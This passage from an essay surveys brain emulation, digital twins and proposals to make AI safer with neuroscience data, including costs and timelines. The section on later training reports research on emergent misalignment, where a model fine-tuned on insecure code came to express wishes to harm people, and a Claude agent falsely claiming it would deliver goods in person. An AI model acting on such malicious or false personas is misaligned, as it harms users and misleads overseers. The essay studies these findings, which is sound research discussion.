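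Language models lack bodily drives for a similar reason. A model can write convincingly as someone who hasn't eaten since yesterday, but it has no falling blood sugar to make food more attractive. A researcher can add hunger to the prompt, much as Shiu and colleagues could imitate hunger in their fly model only by changing the input. The prompt has to specify the hunger and when it ends, whereas an animal's hunger arises from its body and changes its behaviour without being described.

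Finally, a text-based copy has no parts that correspond to a person's neurons. Researchers can learn how a language model works by changing its internal states, as Radford's team did with the unit that tracked favourable reviews. They can't check the result by making the same change in a reviewer's brain, because nobody knows which cells would correspond to that unit. Brain-tuning doesn't solve this, because the scans it uses are far too coarse to pick out single cells.

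### How later training changes the copy

The comparison with human authors fits best just after pre-training, when a model has learned only to predict text. Companies then train it further to be a useful assistant, often by having people rate its answers and making highly rated answers more likely (reinforcement learning from human feedback). *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models were consistently worse at predicting human text after this further training, and didn't fully recover even when researchers retrained them on prediction.

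Suppose people finish a certain sentence with "dog" 60% of the time and "cat" 40%. A good predictor gives the two words those probabilities. If raters slightly prefer "dog", training on their ratings may push its probability to 99%. People still write "cat" 40% of the time, so the model's average prediction error (the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the actual word) rises from 0.67 to 1.85. Its answers also become more uniform than people's. This could be one reason survey twins vary too little, since they usually run on assistants rather than on models that have only been pre-trained, but Peng and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

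Marks, Lindsey and Olah, who work at Anthropic, describe the change as selecting a character. Pre-training teaches a model to portray many people, fictional characters and machines. Further training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users talk to. In a shorter account of the *persona selection model*, Anthropic calls the Assistant "pure roleplay" before this refinement and argues that this basic picture still holds afterwards.

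Some odd behaviour fits this explanation. Claude has written about "our ancestors" when explaining why humans crave sugar. While running a vending machine business, a Claude model told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blazer and a red tie. Nobody would train an assistant to claim to wear clothes, so the model was probably drawing on human characters in its training text.

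A more worrying example is emergent misalignment. When researchers trained a model to write insecure computer code, it also began to express a wish to harm people, even in conversations unrelated to code. Marks and colleagues explain that someone who secretly inserts security flaws is more likely to be malicious, so the training made the Assistant more like a malicious character. When the researchers changed the prompts to ask openly for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this effect, because writing flawed code on request does not suggest malice.

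Marks and colleagues don't know how complete this account is. A model might also have goals that belong to none of its characters, and more training of other kinds could make that more likely. For instance, rewarding a model for completing tasks will strengthen whatever methods succeed, including ones no human author would have used.

### Knowing human values and acting on them

Language models may already have learned a usable picture of human values from text. People write a great deal about what is fair, cruel or admirable, and a model has to capture some of this to predict what they will write next. Brain recordings are scarce and noisy by comparison, so they might add little to this picture.

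This argument seems largely right for widely shared values. In Karpov and colleagues' experiment, scans did not convincingly improve even small language models, and current models are far more capable. The argument is weaker for individuals and minorities, because survey twins tend towards generic answers and represent some groups better than others. More interviews might fix part of this, and they cost much less than scans. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview together with the first round of surveys and experiments.

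The more important reply is that knowing what people value is different from being motivated by it. An author has to know what decent people would find shocking to write a convincing villain. A language model can likewise use its knowledge of human values to portray someone who respects them or someone who violates them. The insecure-code experiments show how easily the character can change. They gave the model no new information about ethics, and it could presumably still explain why sabotage is wrong.

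The games played for money show a similar gap between professed values and conduct. The agents were much better at predicting people's survey answers than how they would divide real money. Using scans only to teach a model which actions people approve of would not close this gap, because it would not make the model act accordingly.

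## Proposals to make AI safer with brain data

Language models have learned a lot about human values from text, but this knowledge doesn't make them act well. Some researchers hope neuroscience can help, because something in the brain makes most people care about others most of the time. Others want to copy simpler abilities, such as recognising a dog in a doctored photograph. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap of about 100 pages, is the main survey of these ideas.

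### Eight proposals

The roadmap's categories come from a framework DeepMind published in 2018. Robustness means an AI copes with unfamiliar or hostile inputs. Specification means it pursues what people meant, not a literal or convenient misreading. Assurance means people can check what it is doing. Some proposals are to simulate a human mind instead, in the hope of achieving all three at once. Mineault and colleagues assess each proposal in words, without scores.

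| Proposal | Aim | Their assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the representations in sensory systems | Robustness | Good models feasible in animals, but a narrow direct route to robust AI |
| Build digital twins with bodies | Simulation | Progress likely, value for safety hard to judge |
| Simulate brains in biophysical detail | Simulation | Perhaps the most direct route to humanlike AI, but slow |
| Build AI from modules based on theories of thinking | Simulation, assurance | Large potential payoff, costly data and engineering |
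| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Specification, robustness | Promising, with no clear result yet on safety |
| Train AI through stages modelled on evolution | Specification | Benefits expected but untested |
| Infer the brain's loss functions | Specification | Promising, but current data may not identify them |
| Apply neuroscience methods to AI's inner workings | Assurance | Useful, though AI researchers may already have absorbed most of them |

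The third proposal is close to brain emulation as usually understood. According to Mineault and colleagues, participants in a recent workshop rated emulation as potentially the most valuable neuroscience approach to AI safety, but also the least feasible. This has led people to turn to the alternatives.

### Copying the brain's perception

The first proposal aims to protect AI from adversarial attacks. In an example shown in The Transmitter, noise too faint for a person to notice made an image classifier label a chihuahua as a microwave, a mistake people don't make. Researchers would build digital twins of animals' visual systems and study what makes their representations stable, or train another network to imitate those representations.

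To estimate how much recording this takes, Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten earlier studies of visual neurons. They fitted curves of this form:

share of explainable variance predicted = σ(*a* log *t* + *c*)

Here *t* is the recording time, *a* and *c* are fitted numbers, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. Extrapolating the curves, they expect a twin to predict 80% of the explainable variance after about 3 hours of recording in macaque V1, 8 hours in mouse V1 and 26 hours in macaque V4. Electrode sessions usually last no more than 3 or 4 hours, so recording enough data from V4 would take several days.

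These figures are for learning to predict individual neurons. The shared core, the part worth copying into an AI, improves much more slowly with added data. In the most closely examined mouse dataset, *a* was 1.13 for the readout and 0.15 for the core. From the same starting accuracy, a gain that requires doubling the readout's data would therefore require multiplying the core's data by about 185 (2 to the power 1.13/0.15). Pooling recordings from many animals helps because they can all contribute to the same core.

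They then tested the idea in simulation, using a robust artificial network as a stand-in for the brain. This network served as the teacher. A student network that learned only from the teacher's answers was right on 45% of attacked examples when training data were scarcest. Training the student to match the teacher's internal activity as well raised this to 62%. But ordinary adversarial training, without the teacher's activity, reached 68%, and combining the two methods added at most one more percentage point.

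In a second simulation, the team added noise to the teacher's activity, and noise of no more than 10% of the signal was enough to eliminate the benefit. Single responses from real neurons are usually far noisier than that, which may be why Li and colleagues' mouse data helped mainly after a predictive model had denoised them.

Mineault and colleagues conclude that the direct path from neural data to robust AI is "rather narrow", and put more hope in discovering principles that engineers could reuse. Participants in a workshop described in the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Summary* (2024) similarly saw digital twins as a source of hypotheses, not as complete theories of the brain. To learn how a brain resists adversarial images, researchers still need to record its responses to them, since most existing data come from ordinary images.

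### Giving the twin a body

An embodied digital twin would model a whole animal or person, including the senses and body, along with the surroundings. Researchers would train a network on recordings to predict the next moment of neural activity and behaviour from the moments before it. They would then connect the network to a simulated body and train it further on situations that the recordings don't cover.

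Researchers have built early versions for animals. In an experiment that Mineault and colleagues cite, a network learned to move a simulated rat the way real rats move, and its internal activity came to resemble activity in the real rats' movement circuits.

Even a good twin will soon diverge from the animal, so Mineault and colleagues judge it using the distinction between weather and climate. It should predict the next few moments closely, but over longer periods it need only behave as such an animal typically would. They also discuss an "embodied Turing test", in which a human judge tries to tell a virtual animal from a living one. That test should not be relied on alone, because the digital sphinx walks realistically like a fly despite having a worm's wiring.

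A human twin would need far more data than anyone has. Mineault and colleagues found about 100,000 hours of neural recordings in open archives, but the largest share comes from epilepsy patients, whose electrodes mostly pick up the combined activity of many cells. Recordings of single neurons in animals came to about 3.3 million neuron-hours (one neuron recorded for one hour). The OmniMouse recordings, with 3.1 million neurons, would roughly double that total if each session lasted an hour.

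It's also unclear how much data would be enough. Mineault and colleagues estimated the number of independent patterns in neural activity at about 30 for the worm and hundreds for the larval zebrafish. Estimates for the mouse range from 10,000 to a million.

Many possible systems could behave intelligently, but only some of them would be safe for people. Requiring a system to match human neural activity and control a humanlike body would leave fewer candidates, and Mineault and colleagues hope that a larger share of those would be safe. They say this premise needs careful examination, and I think it is the weakest part of the proposal. A constraint helps only if it excludes dangerous systems more often than safe ones, and a model of an aggressive person would match human brain data too. The 50 fly vision models also show that networks with the same wiring map and task can work differently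 inside.

### Working out what the brain rewards

Brains, like AI models, seem to learn by reducing a loss or increasing a reward, and copying that loss or reward function may be easier than copying a finished brain. If researchers could write down the brain's reward function, they could keep the parts that make people cooperative and leave out those that make them aggressive or inclined to seek power.

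One way to look for it uses dopamine. Many dopamine neurons fire more when things turn out better than expected and less when they turn out worse. In the simplest textbook model, this surprise signal *δ* is:

*δ* = *r* + *V*₂ − *V*₁

Here *r* is the reward, *V*₁ is how much future reward the animal expected beforehand, and *V*₂ is how much it expects afterwards. Mineault and colleagues suggest working backwards from the dopamine signal *δ* to the reward, which gives *r* = *δ* + *V*₁ − *V*₂. If *δ* is 1, *V*₁ is 5 and *V*₂ is 3, the reward was 3. But if *V*₁ was 6, the same signal implies a reward of 4. So researchers also need to know the animal's expectations, which are hidden.

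Real rewards are also more complicated than *r*. There are many, including food, sleep, affection and social recognition. They change over a lifetime, and some weaken as the animal gets enough. Mineault and colleagues see this satiation as a possible safeguard, since an AI that became sated with making paperclips would have less reason to turn the whole world into them. They also note that some rewards, possibly including money, never fully saturate.

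Songbirds offer the best clue to how a brain acquires a more abstract goal. A young bird memorises its tutor's song, then practises. Its dopamine neurons fire in bursts when a note comes out better than expected and fire less when it comes out worse, so the bird is rewarding itself for meeting a standard it learned from its tutor. People may pick up some cultural values in a similar way, but nobody has traced the circuits involved.

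Another approach is to train artificial networks on different objectives and see which network ends up most like the brain. So far this hasn't distinguished well between objectives. In one study, a network trained to predict the next word and a network trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain responses of people who spoke only English, even though those people's brains had presumably not been learning to translate German. Scores on a standard benchmark for visual models have also barely moved in six years.

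### Why Byrnes would map the hypothalamus first

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem includes the cortex and makes up about 96% of the brain by his rough estimate. It starts out with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. Its circuits are largely innate and supply the rewards that train the learning subsystem. On this theory, human kindness ultimately depends on fairly simple steering circuits.

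In *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* (2023), Byrnes argues that the order of discovery matters because researchers who understand the cortex first will be able to build powerful learning machines without knowing how to give them anything like compassion. He complains that most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms study the cortex and other learning areas.

Byrnes expects connectomics to help AI safety more than it helps anyone build stronger AI. In the cortex, a connectome mostly shows the results of one animal's learning, which reveal little about the learning algorithm. The hypothalamus contains hundreds of specialised circuits, each wired for a particular job, so there researchers want to know the wiring itself. Byrnes adds that they would also need follow-up experiments and preferably maps of neuropeptides and their receptors, and that human social drives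 may differ even from those of chimpanzees.

Marblestone and Payne make a similar argument in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, which asks the US government for $150 million over five years to map five mammal brains: a male and a female mouse, a prairie vole, a tree shrew and a naked mole-rat. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, tree shrews defend territories, and naked mole-rats live in highly cooperative colonies, so comparing their brains might reveal which circuits produce which social instincts. They argue that today's AI training rewards good outward behaviour and may leave hidden drives unchanged, as with a sociopath who has learned to seem kind.

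Both authors have a stake in the plan. Payne runs E11 Bio, which is developing the cheaper mapping method they would use, and Marblestone co-founded the organisation behind it. Payne also spoke on connectomics and AI safety at Foresight Institute's *Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024).

The comparison looks underpowered to me. A vole's brain will differ from a mouse's in a great many ways, and with only one or two animals per species, researchers won't be able to tell species differences from individual ones. A map can still suggest candidates to test by switching cells on and off in living animals, as Shiu and colleagues did with the fly, but those tests would take additional years and money.

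### Training AI to imitate brain activity

In *WBE and DRL*, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, suggests that a network could learn directly from brain activity, using fMRI, EEG (electrical recordings from the scalp) or eye movements as examples to imitate. Gwern presents this as a shortcut and an alternative to both whole brain emulation and ordinary deep learning.

The idea resembles distillation, in which a small network learns from a larger one. If the larger network gives a picture a 70% probability of being a cat, 25% a fox and 5% a dog, the small one learns more from those figures than from the label "cat", because they also show which animals look alike. Gwern hopes brain activity would similarly supply information that a person's final answer leaves out. *Research direction*, a forum post, applies the idea to AI safety by proposing to add brain scans, speech and movement to the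 text that models already learn from.

Mineault and colleagues describe a version for language models. Before answering, a model would generate "hidden brain tokens" meant to match the brain activity of a person thinking about the same problem, then use them to write its answer. Training would reward humanlike steps as well as the right conclusion.

### The argument the proposals share

These proposals differ in method, but most of them rely on something like the following argument:

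1. Human brains have properties that would make AI safer.
2. Brain data reveal these properties better than behaviour does.
3. Training can transfer them to an AI.
4. Researchers can do all this in time to matter and at a bearable cost.

### Are human brains safe to copy?

One objection to the first premise is that people fight wars, favour their own groups and deceive each other. Mineault and colleagues accept that a faithful copy of a human brain would inherit these faults, and doubt that copying an exemplary person such as Gandhi would solve the problem. They recommend copying only selected properties, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate.

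Selecting which human properties to copy works only if the good ones can be separated from the bad ones. Nobody knows whether engineers could copy the wish for approval without the conformity and status-seeking that often come with it. People also behave well partly because they depend on others and others can stop them. An AI that runs much faster than a person and can copy itself could be less dependent on others and harder to stop.

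Defenders can reply that a humanlike AI need only be safer than the alternative. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave three reasons to expect this of emulations: people would understand them, they would share human values, and they would arrive slowly enough for society to prepare. Mineault and colleagues find flaws in each reason but think the comparison is the right one. I agree, although the premise then depends on how badly other methods of aligning AI turn out.

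The premise that brain data can make AI safer is much easier to accept for perception than for values. A car that always recognises a child in the road is safer than one that sometimes doesn't. But data from the visual cortex wouldn't give an AI good values, and better perception would make an AI with bad goals more effective at pursuing them.

### An hour of behaviour and an hour of recording

A bit is the amount of information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Mineault and colleagues collected estimates of how many bits per second people express through behaviour and how many bits per second researchers have decoded from human brains. The hourly figures are these rates multiplied by 3,600.

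| Source | Bits per second | Bits per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | 39 | 140,000 |
| Many kinds of visible behaviour | 10 | 36,000 |
| Electrodes in the brain, decoding speech | 13.3 | 48,000 |
| fMRI, decoding text | 7.0 | 25,000 |
| EEG, spelling | 1.3 | 4,700 |
| Functional ultrasound, decoding intended movements | 0.09 | 300 |

The two figures for behaviour come from separate studies and probably count information differently. The figures for the brain are minimums, since a better decoder might extract more from the same recording. But an hour of brain recording has no clear advantage over an hour of talking, which is far cheaper to record.

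Very little of the recorded information is likely to concern values. Suppose a volunteer lies in a scanner for an hour and rates 240 actions from 1 (very wrong) to 4 (fine). Each rating provides at most 2 bits, so all the ratings together provide at most 480. At the rate in the table, the scans would provide about 25,000 bits. But a decoder that reads text from scans mostly recovers the words the volunteer was reading, which the researchers already know because they chose them. If the scans also held 2 bits about each judgment beyond what the rating captured, that would add another 480 bits, about 2% of what the decoder extracts.

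Those few bits could still be valuable if there were no other way to get them. Mineault and colleagues suggest looking at states that people hide or can't describe, such as malice, flattery and the intuitions behind quick social judgments. To train on such states, researchers need examples they can label with confidence. Malice is hard to label because a volunteer who lies at the experimenter's request isn't being malicious, and one who is malicious is unlikely to admit it.

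Richer kinds of behaviour may capture much of the same information. Mineault and colleagues describe a project in which people judged which pictures were most alike. Researchers used these judgments, without any brain recordings, to fine-tune vision models, which then performed better on unfamiliar images and learned new categories from fewer examples. The second premise therefore seems doubtful for values that people are willing and able to express, and unproven for the rest.

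### Can training transfer what matters?

Foresight Institute, which offers grants for this kind of work, says that AI models informed by neuroscience already show benefits for robustness and alignment. Experiments with networks trained on neural recordings modestly support the claim about robustness. Karpov and colleagues made the one direct attempt to use brain scans of people making moral judgments, and it failed.

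A forum post on that project, *Inducing human-like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, gives another reason to keep trying. A language model can already play many characters, so training on brain scans might only need to make it favour the more humanlike ones. This would take much less data than teaching it morality from scratch. However, humanlike characters include villains, and developers can already shape a model's character with written examples, which are much easier to produce than scans.

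Transferring a reward function raises a different problem. An innate circuit for compassion presumably responds to things like a crying face, and it shapes a child who has a body, parents and years of experience. An AI has none of these, so engineers would have to decide what should trigger the circuit and what upbringing should go with it. Byrnes expects to edit the drives before installing them. His plan is also better suited to an AI that learns from its own rewards, as animals do, than to one that learns mostly from text. When he wrote about connectomics in 2023, he expected language models to plateau before they could transform the world, but they have advanced a long way since.

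### Time and cost

Mineault and colleagues estimate that the number of neurons researchers can record at once doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging. The computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Over five years, these rates would multiply the number of neurons recorded by about 2 with electrodes and about 9 with imaging, and AI computing power by 64 to 1,000. The speed of AI progress made Schons less confident in AI safety as a reason to work on emulation.

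The best reply is that the smaller proposals don't have to wait for an emulation. Marblestone and Payne expect their first mouse connectome by the end of the second year, and $150 million is little compared with what companies spend on AI. The data would also be useful for medicine whatever happens with AI. AI might speed up the work, particularly proofreading wiring maps. But even with a finished map, researchers would still have to work out how a reward circuit functions and then show that a copy of it improves an AI. Mineault and colleagues had in mind projects lasting up to seven years.

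### The risk of speeding up AI

Knowledge of the brain could also make AI more capable, which would leave less time to make it safe. *NeuroAI and Beyond*, based on a workshop held by the US National Science Foundation in August 2025, proposes using principles from the brain to fix weaknesses in current AI, including brittle learning, high energy use and an inability to deal with the physical world. Some of these fixes would also count as safety work, because less brittle learning makes a network more robust, but a more robust network could be used in weapons as easily as in cars.

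Emulation research risks helping people build brainlike AI that doesn't emulate anyone. Byrnes thinks that anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it would already know enough to build such AI, and that somebody probably would. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* says connectomics might be an exception if it doesn't reveal the brain's learning algorithm.

One could answer that language models have advanced with little help from recent neuroscience, so a few more brain maps would hardly speed them up. That argument lowers both the expected risk and the expected benefit, unless knowledge of rewards turns out to be easier to use than knowledge of learning. Byrnes is betting that it will. But a whole-brain map can't guarantee his preferred order of discovery, because it includes the cortex as well as the hypothalamus, and Marblestone and Payne would publish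 all of it. They also promote their maps as a template for energy-efficient computer chips.

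## How the cases compare and how far they are from a human emulation

Any plan to use emulations, whether for AI safety or medicine, depends on how much of an emulation researchers can already build. The table compares the main models.

| Model | Neurons recorded | Wiring | What researchers fitted | What it predicts | Learns after fitting? | Body? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse visual cortex twins | 0.01–0.1% of the brain | not used | a shared network and 515 numbers per neuron | responses to new videos | no | no |
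| MICrONS wiring rule | about 0.1% | one cubic millimetre, partly corrected | the link between similar responses and connections | how often neurons connect, on average | no | no |
| Fly brain simulation | none in the mapped fly | whole brain | one number | which neurons respond or trigger a behaviour | no | no |
| Fly brain and nerve cord | none in the mapped fly | whole brain and cord | almost nothing new | some pathways from senses to muscles | slightly, and unreliably | yes |
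| Eon's virtual fly | none in the mapped fly | whole brain | hand-made links and trained controllers | nothing yet checked against living flies | no | yes |
| Fly vision model | none used in training | typical optic lobe | 734 numbers, by training on a task | responses to light and motion | no | no |
| BAAIWorm | at most about half | known; 136 of 302 neurons modelled | synapses, to match recorded correlations | crawling towards a chemical | no | yes |
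| ZAPBench fish models | 50–80% | not used | network weights | the next 30 seconds of activity | no | no |
| TRIBE v2 | none individually | not used | weights on features from other AI models | brain scans | no | no |
| Language models of individuals | none | not used | usually only a prompt about the person | answers and choices | only through written notes | no |

Zanichelli and colleagues made a similar comparison, scoring earlier simulations from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. None scored highly on all ten, and some dimensions were missing from every simulation.

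### Joining activity to wiring

The mouse twins predict activity without the brain's mechanism, while the fly brain simulation has much of the mechanism but guesses its settings.

Functional connectomics could join the two approaches. MICrONS did this for a small piece of mouse cortex, and the Fish Fire&Wire project has now done it for most of a larval zebrafish's brain. Janelia says the project's goals include building models of brain-wide activity that are consistent with the wiring, and predicting activity from anatomy. According to Schons, the combined zebrafish data took hundreds of attempts and have cost more than $10 million since 2019. Papers on the new map are still embargoed, so it will be a while before anyone knows how much the wiring helps in modeling activity.

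A Harvard-led atlas of a different fish, a seven-day-old larva, records some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss. According to Google Research, it includes 30 million synapses and the molecular types of 40,000 neurons. It isn't a complete wiring map, but researchers could use it to estimate how cells of each type behave.

Zanichelli and colleagues want to use small animals to learn a general translation from structure to function. Researchers would train a model to predict a neuron's behaviour from its shape, connections and molecules, in animals where they can measure all four. They would then apply the model to mammals, where they can map the structure but can't record most of the neurons.

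They need this shortcut because researchers can't yet record a whole mouse brain at the speed required. Researchers can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements a second. Recording all 70 million neurons 200 times a second, the rate Schons uses, would produce 14 billion, 700 times as many. If the data rate keeps growing a hundredfold every 17 years, as it has since 2008, that will take about 24 years for a mouse brain and about 50 for a human brain. Even 50 years may be optimistic, because light doesn't penetrate far into a large brain and electrodes damage the tissue they pass through.

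Schons calls the shortcut speculative but surprisingly underexplored. A translation learned from fish might fail in the mouse cortex, where neurons of the same type are much less alike. Different settings can also produce the same activity, so the small-animal studies would need to switch neurons on and off as well as record from them.

### Why a frozen brain can't remember

Plasticity is the largest gap. Zanichelli and colleagues don't include it in their minimum requirements for an emulation, so a model could qualify and still be unable to form new memories. Schons argues that any viable emulation must include it.

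The fly brain simulation has no plasticity, so its state consists only of each neuron's voltage and synaptic input, which fade within a fraction of a second. By the equations given earlier, the effect of one incoming spike on a resting neuron's voltage falls to about 0.01% of its peak after 200 milliseconds. Loops of neurons can keep a signal going for longer, but once the activity dies away, the model returns to its starting state. A smell will then produce the same response whether the simulated fly was fed or punished a minute earlier.

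In a living fly, the experience would have made changes to some synapses that remained after the activity stopped. A detailed enough scan might capture changes like these made before the animal died. A model with fixed connections would then resemble a person with severe amnesia who keeps old memories but can't form lasting new ones.

Adding plasticity requires rules for how synapses change, including changes that last for seconds and changes that last for years. A common rule in models strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, but real synapses also respond to chemicals such as dopamine, and neurons grow new connections and lose old ones. Zanichelli and colleagues note that sensors exist for only a small fraction of the hundreds of chemical signals that alter how neurons behave.

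To measure the rule for how a synapse changes with experience, researchers need to know its strength before and after an experience, and what the two neurons it connects did in between. Electron microscopy can't provide both strengths because it requires a dead, sliced brain. Light microscopy can follow synapses in a living animal, but only a small sample near the brain's surface.

Researchers can compare trained animals with untrained ones, but differences between individuals make the effects of learning hard to detect. If a connection's strength has a standard deviation of 40% of its average across animals, and learning changes that average by 10%, researchers would need about 250 animals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the change. Pooling many similar synapses would reduce that number but hide which ones had changed.

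A wiring map can still help explain learning when researchers already know something about the plasticity. *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells*, from Columbia's Zuckerman Institute, describes a September 2026 *Nature* study of the elephantnose fish. The fish senses its surroundings with electric pulses, and its brain learns to cancel the interference those pulses cause. Some cells in the circuit learn quickly and others slowly, and nobody knew why the circuit needed both. The map showed that the circuit always pairs fast cells with slow ones. The researchers concluded that the fast cells adapt quickly but are prone to errors from noise, while the slow cells keep the cancellation stable.

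In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) call the result the most complete mechanistic model of learning in a vertebrate brain so far. But the model covers one specialised circuit, and the map alone didn't reveal the learning rules. An emulation would need such rules for every kind of synapse in the brain.

### The price of a mouse connectome

In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that mapping a whole mouse brain would take up to 17 years. Imaging would take about five of those years, using 20 electron microscopes. E11 Bio (2024) breaks down the estimate, and Schons gives similar figures for imaging and proofreading.

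| Stage | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | 5 years |
| Alignment and tracing by software | about $800 million | 2 years |
| Proofreading by people | $7–21 billion | 7–15 years |

Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics* estimates that proofreading a mouse brain would take about 100,000 person-years, roughly 3,000 times what the FlyWire brain took. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is a little under three hours per neuron. This seems optimistic compared with Schons's figure of 40 hours or more for a complex mouse neuron, although many mouse neurons are much smaller and simpler.

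Schons now sees a path to a complete map in about five years for $100 million, because of three advances:

- **Expansion microscopy.** Researchers soak the tissue in a polymer that swells it to about 20 times its original width. Light microscopes normally can't resolve anything much smaller than 200 nanometres, but in swollen tissue the same microscope can resolve details of about 10 to 20 nanometres. A mouse brain of 450 cubic millimetres would become 3.6 litres of gel. Fluorescent labels can also show which receptors and other proteins a synapse contains.
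- **Protein barcodes.** E11 Bio makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, which coloured antibodies then reveal. If two fragments have the same combination, they probably belong to the same cell. Twenty proteins that are each either present or absent would give about a million combinations.
- **Automated proofreading.** Google's PATHFINDER has learned from thousands of corrected neurons what a real one looks like. When the tracing software proposes joining two fragments, PATHFINDER scores whether the result is biologically plausible. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold.

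An 80-fold reduction would lower Wellcome's proofreading cost to between $90 million and $260 million, which would leave little or nothing in Schons's budget for imaging the brain. Reaching $100 million would require further savings, perhaps from barcodes. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons estimates that a first mouse connectome would cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and later ones in the tens of millions, which seems more realistic.

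Past spending also suggests caution. The New York Times (2025) reports that MICrONS began as a $100 million effort to scan one cubic millimetre. More than 150 scientists worked on it for over seven years, according to NIH's *Scientists map unprecedented detail of connections and visual perception*. Schons's budget would have to cover more than 400 times as much tissue, though the comparison is somewhat unfair because MICrONS also recorded neurons and had to invent many of its methods.

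The new methods haven't yet worked at close to this scale. A US grant listed by HigherGov funds an attempt to show that high-resolution expansion works on pieces larger than a cubic millimetre, about ten times the current record. Researchers could cut the brain into smaller blocks, but they would then have to match every axon across the cuts.

### Mouse projects in late 2026

Nobody has finished mapping a whole mouse brain. In September 2026 Januszewski and Jain described the map of the male fly's nervous system as the largest finished so far by number of neurons, and said that work on part of the mouse brain was under way. HigherGov's *Brain Connects* describes a Harvard-led pilot that will image 10 cubic millimetres, about a fiftieth of the mouse brain, and map the hippocampal formation, which is important for memory.

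Funding for connectome mapping has been unstable. The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts* reports that mouse connectome teams lost US grants in 2025, and that Harvard offered to cover part of the loss. The US National Institutes of Health is still inviting proposals for scalable mapping technology, due in February 2027, according to NJIT's *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*. In Britain, UKRI's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a project that aims to extend mapping "to the mouse and beyond".

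Smaller projects may also spread the methods. The Transmitter's *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology* (2026) covers Davi Bock's plan to apply the technology across biology. Bock's laboratory took the 21 million images behind the fruit fly connectome.

### Scanning and running a human brain

A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but roughly 2,700 times the volume, and imaging time and storage depend on volume. Wellcome's mouse plan would use 20 electron microscopes for five years, or 100 microscope-years. At the same speed, a human brain would take about 270,000 microscope-years, so finishing in a decade would require about 27,000 microscopes.

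The images would also be enormous. To trace the thinnest axons, researchers need about one measurement for every cube 10 nanometres wide. A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ such cubes, which take up a petabyte at one byte each. A human brain of 1.2 million cubic millimetres would therefore take up 1.2 zettabytes, or 1.2 billion terabytes. This is within the 1 to 1.4 zettabytes given in the web edition of Zanichelli and colleagues' report. The original report gives 2 to 2.8, as if each cube took two bytes. The best compression they cite reduces storage up to 128-fold, which would still leave about 9 million of the 1.2 billion terabytes.

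Schons multiplies the mouse estimate by 1,000 and gets about $100 billion for the first human connectome. Scaling by volume would more than double that figure. Either way, the connectome alone would cost more than the tens of billions Schons expects for the whole emulation, so that forecast can hold only if mapping becomes much cheaper first.

Running the model would be easier than obtaining the data. At the original report's allowance of 15 to 30 kilobytes per simulated neuron, 86 billion neurons would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. A large AI graphics processor holds 288 gigabytes, so it would take 4,500 to 9,000 of them just to store the model. Schons estimates that a human simulation would need about 20,000 processors, compared with 20 for a mouse. Plasticity would increase the memory needed. With 2,000 synapses per neuron, each extra four-byte number per synapse would take another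 0.7 petabytes.

Speed is harder because neurons on different processors have to exchange signals constantly. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 processors, but the simulation ran at 1/120th of real time, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours to simulate. They also extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron only about 600 synapses, so the simulation tested computing at human scale but did not emulate anyone's brain.

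### What the field expects

Schons bases the following forecasts on conversations with experts and on trends in the technology. The forecasts for mice and humans also assume that a smaller emulation succeeds first.

| Brain | Cost of a first emulation | Expected date | Possible overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish | about $100 million | within 3 to 8 years | not given |
| Mouse | about $1 billion | 2030s | 10 times the cost, 10 more years |
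| Human | tens of billions | late 2040s | 10 times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

With the longest delay, a human emulation would arrive in the late 2090s. Zanichelli and colleagues similarly expect emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. They suggest that a human emulation would need an international coalition on the scale of the Human Genome Project. An Allen Institute article repeated the timelines in May 2026, but it isn't independent support because it draws on Schons and on Anton Arkhipov, an Allen researcher who co-wrote the report.

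The fly and fish forecasts are the most plausible, because researchers already have the wiring diagrams and can image most of a larval fish's neurons. But a faithful model would also need measurements of plasticity and chemical signalling that nobody has made across a whole brain. The later dates also assume far more investment. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and that basic neuroscience worldwide has received about half a billion dollars a year.

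Schons expects the first emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to combine data from many individuals. Copying a particular person, with their memories and personality, would be a further step.

### Emulation after human-level AI

Language models have already reached human level at many tasks, about two decades before Schons's central date for a human emulation. The remaining case for emulation in AI safety is that people might trust a copied human more than an artificial system, and could run many copies to oversee AI or do research.

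The running costs make this unattractive. If a processor rents for $2 an hour, 20,000 of them cost $40,000 an hour. Even if the emulation ran as fast as a living brain, it would do only one person-hour of work in that hour, and an expert who charges $200 an hour would cost 1/200 as much. If a large language model needs 16 processors, the same hardware could run 1,250 copies of it. Cheaper chips would lower the running costs of both emulations and language models.

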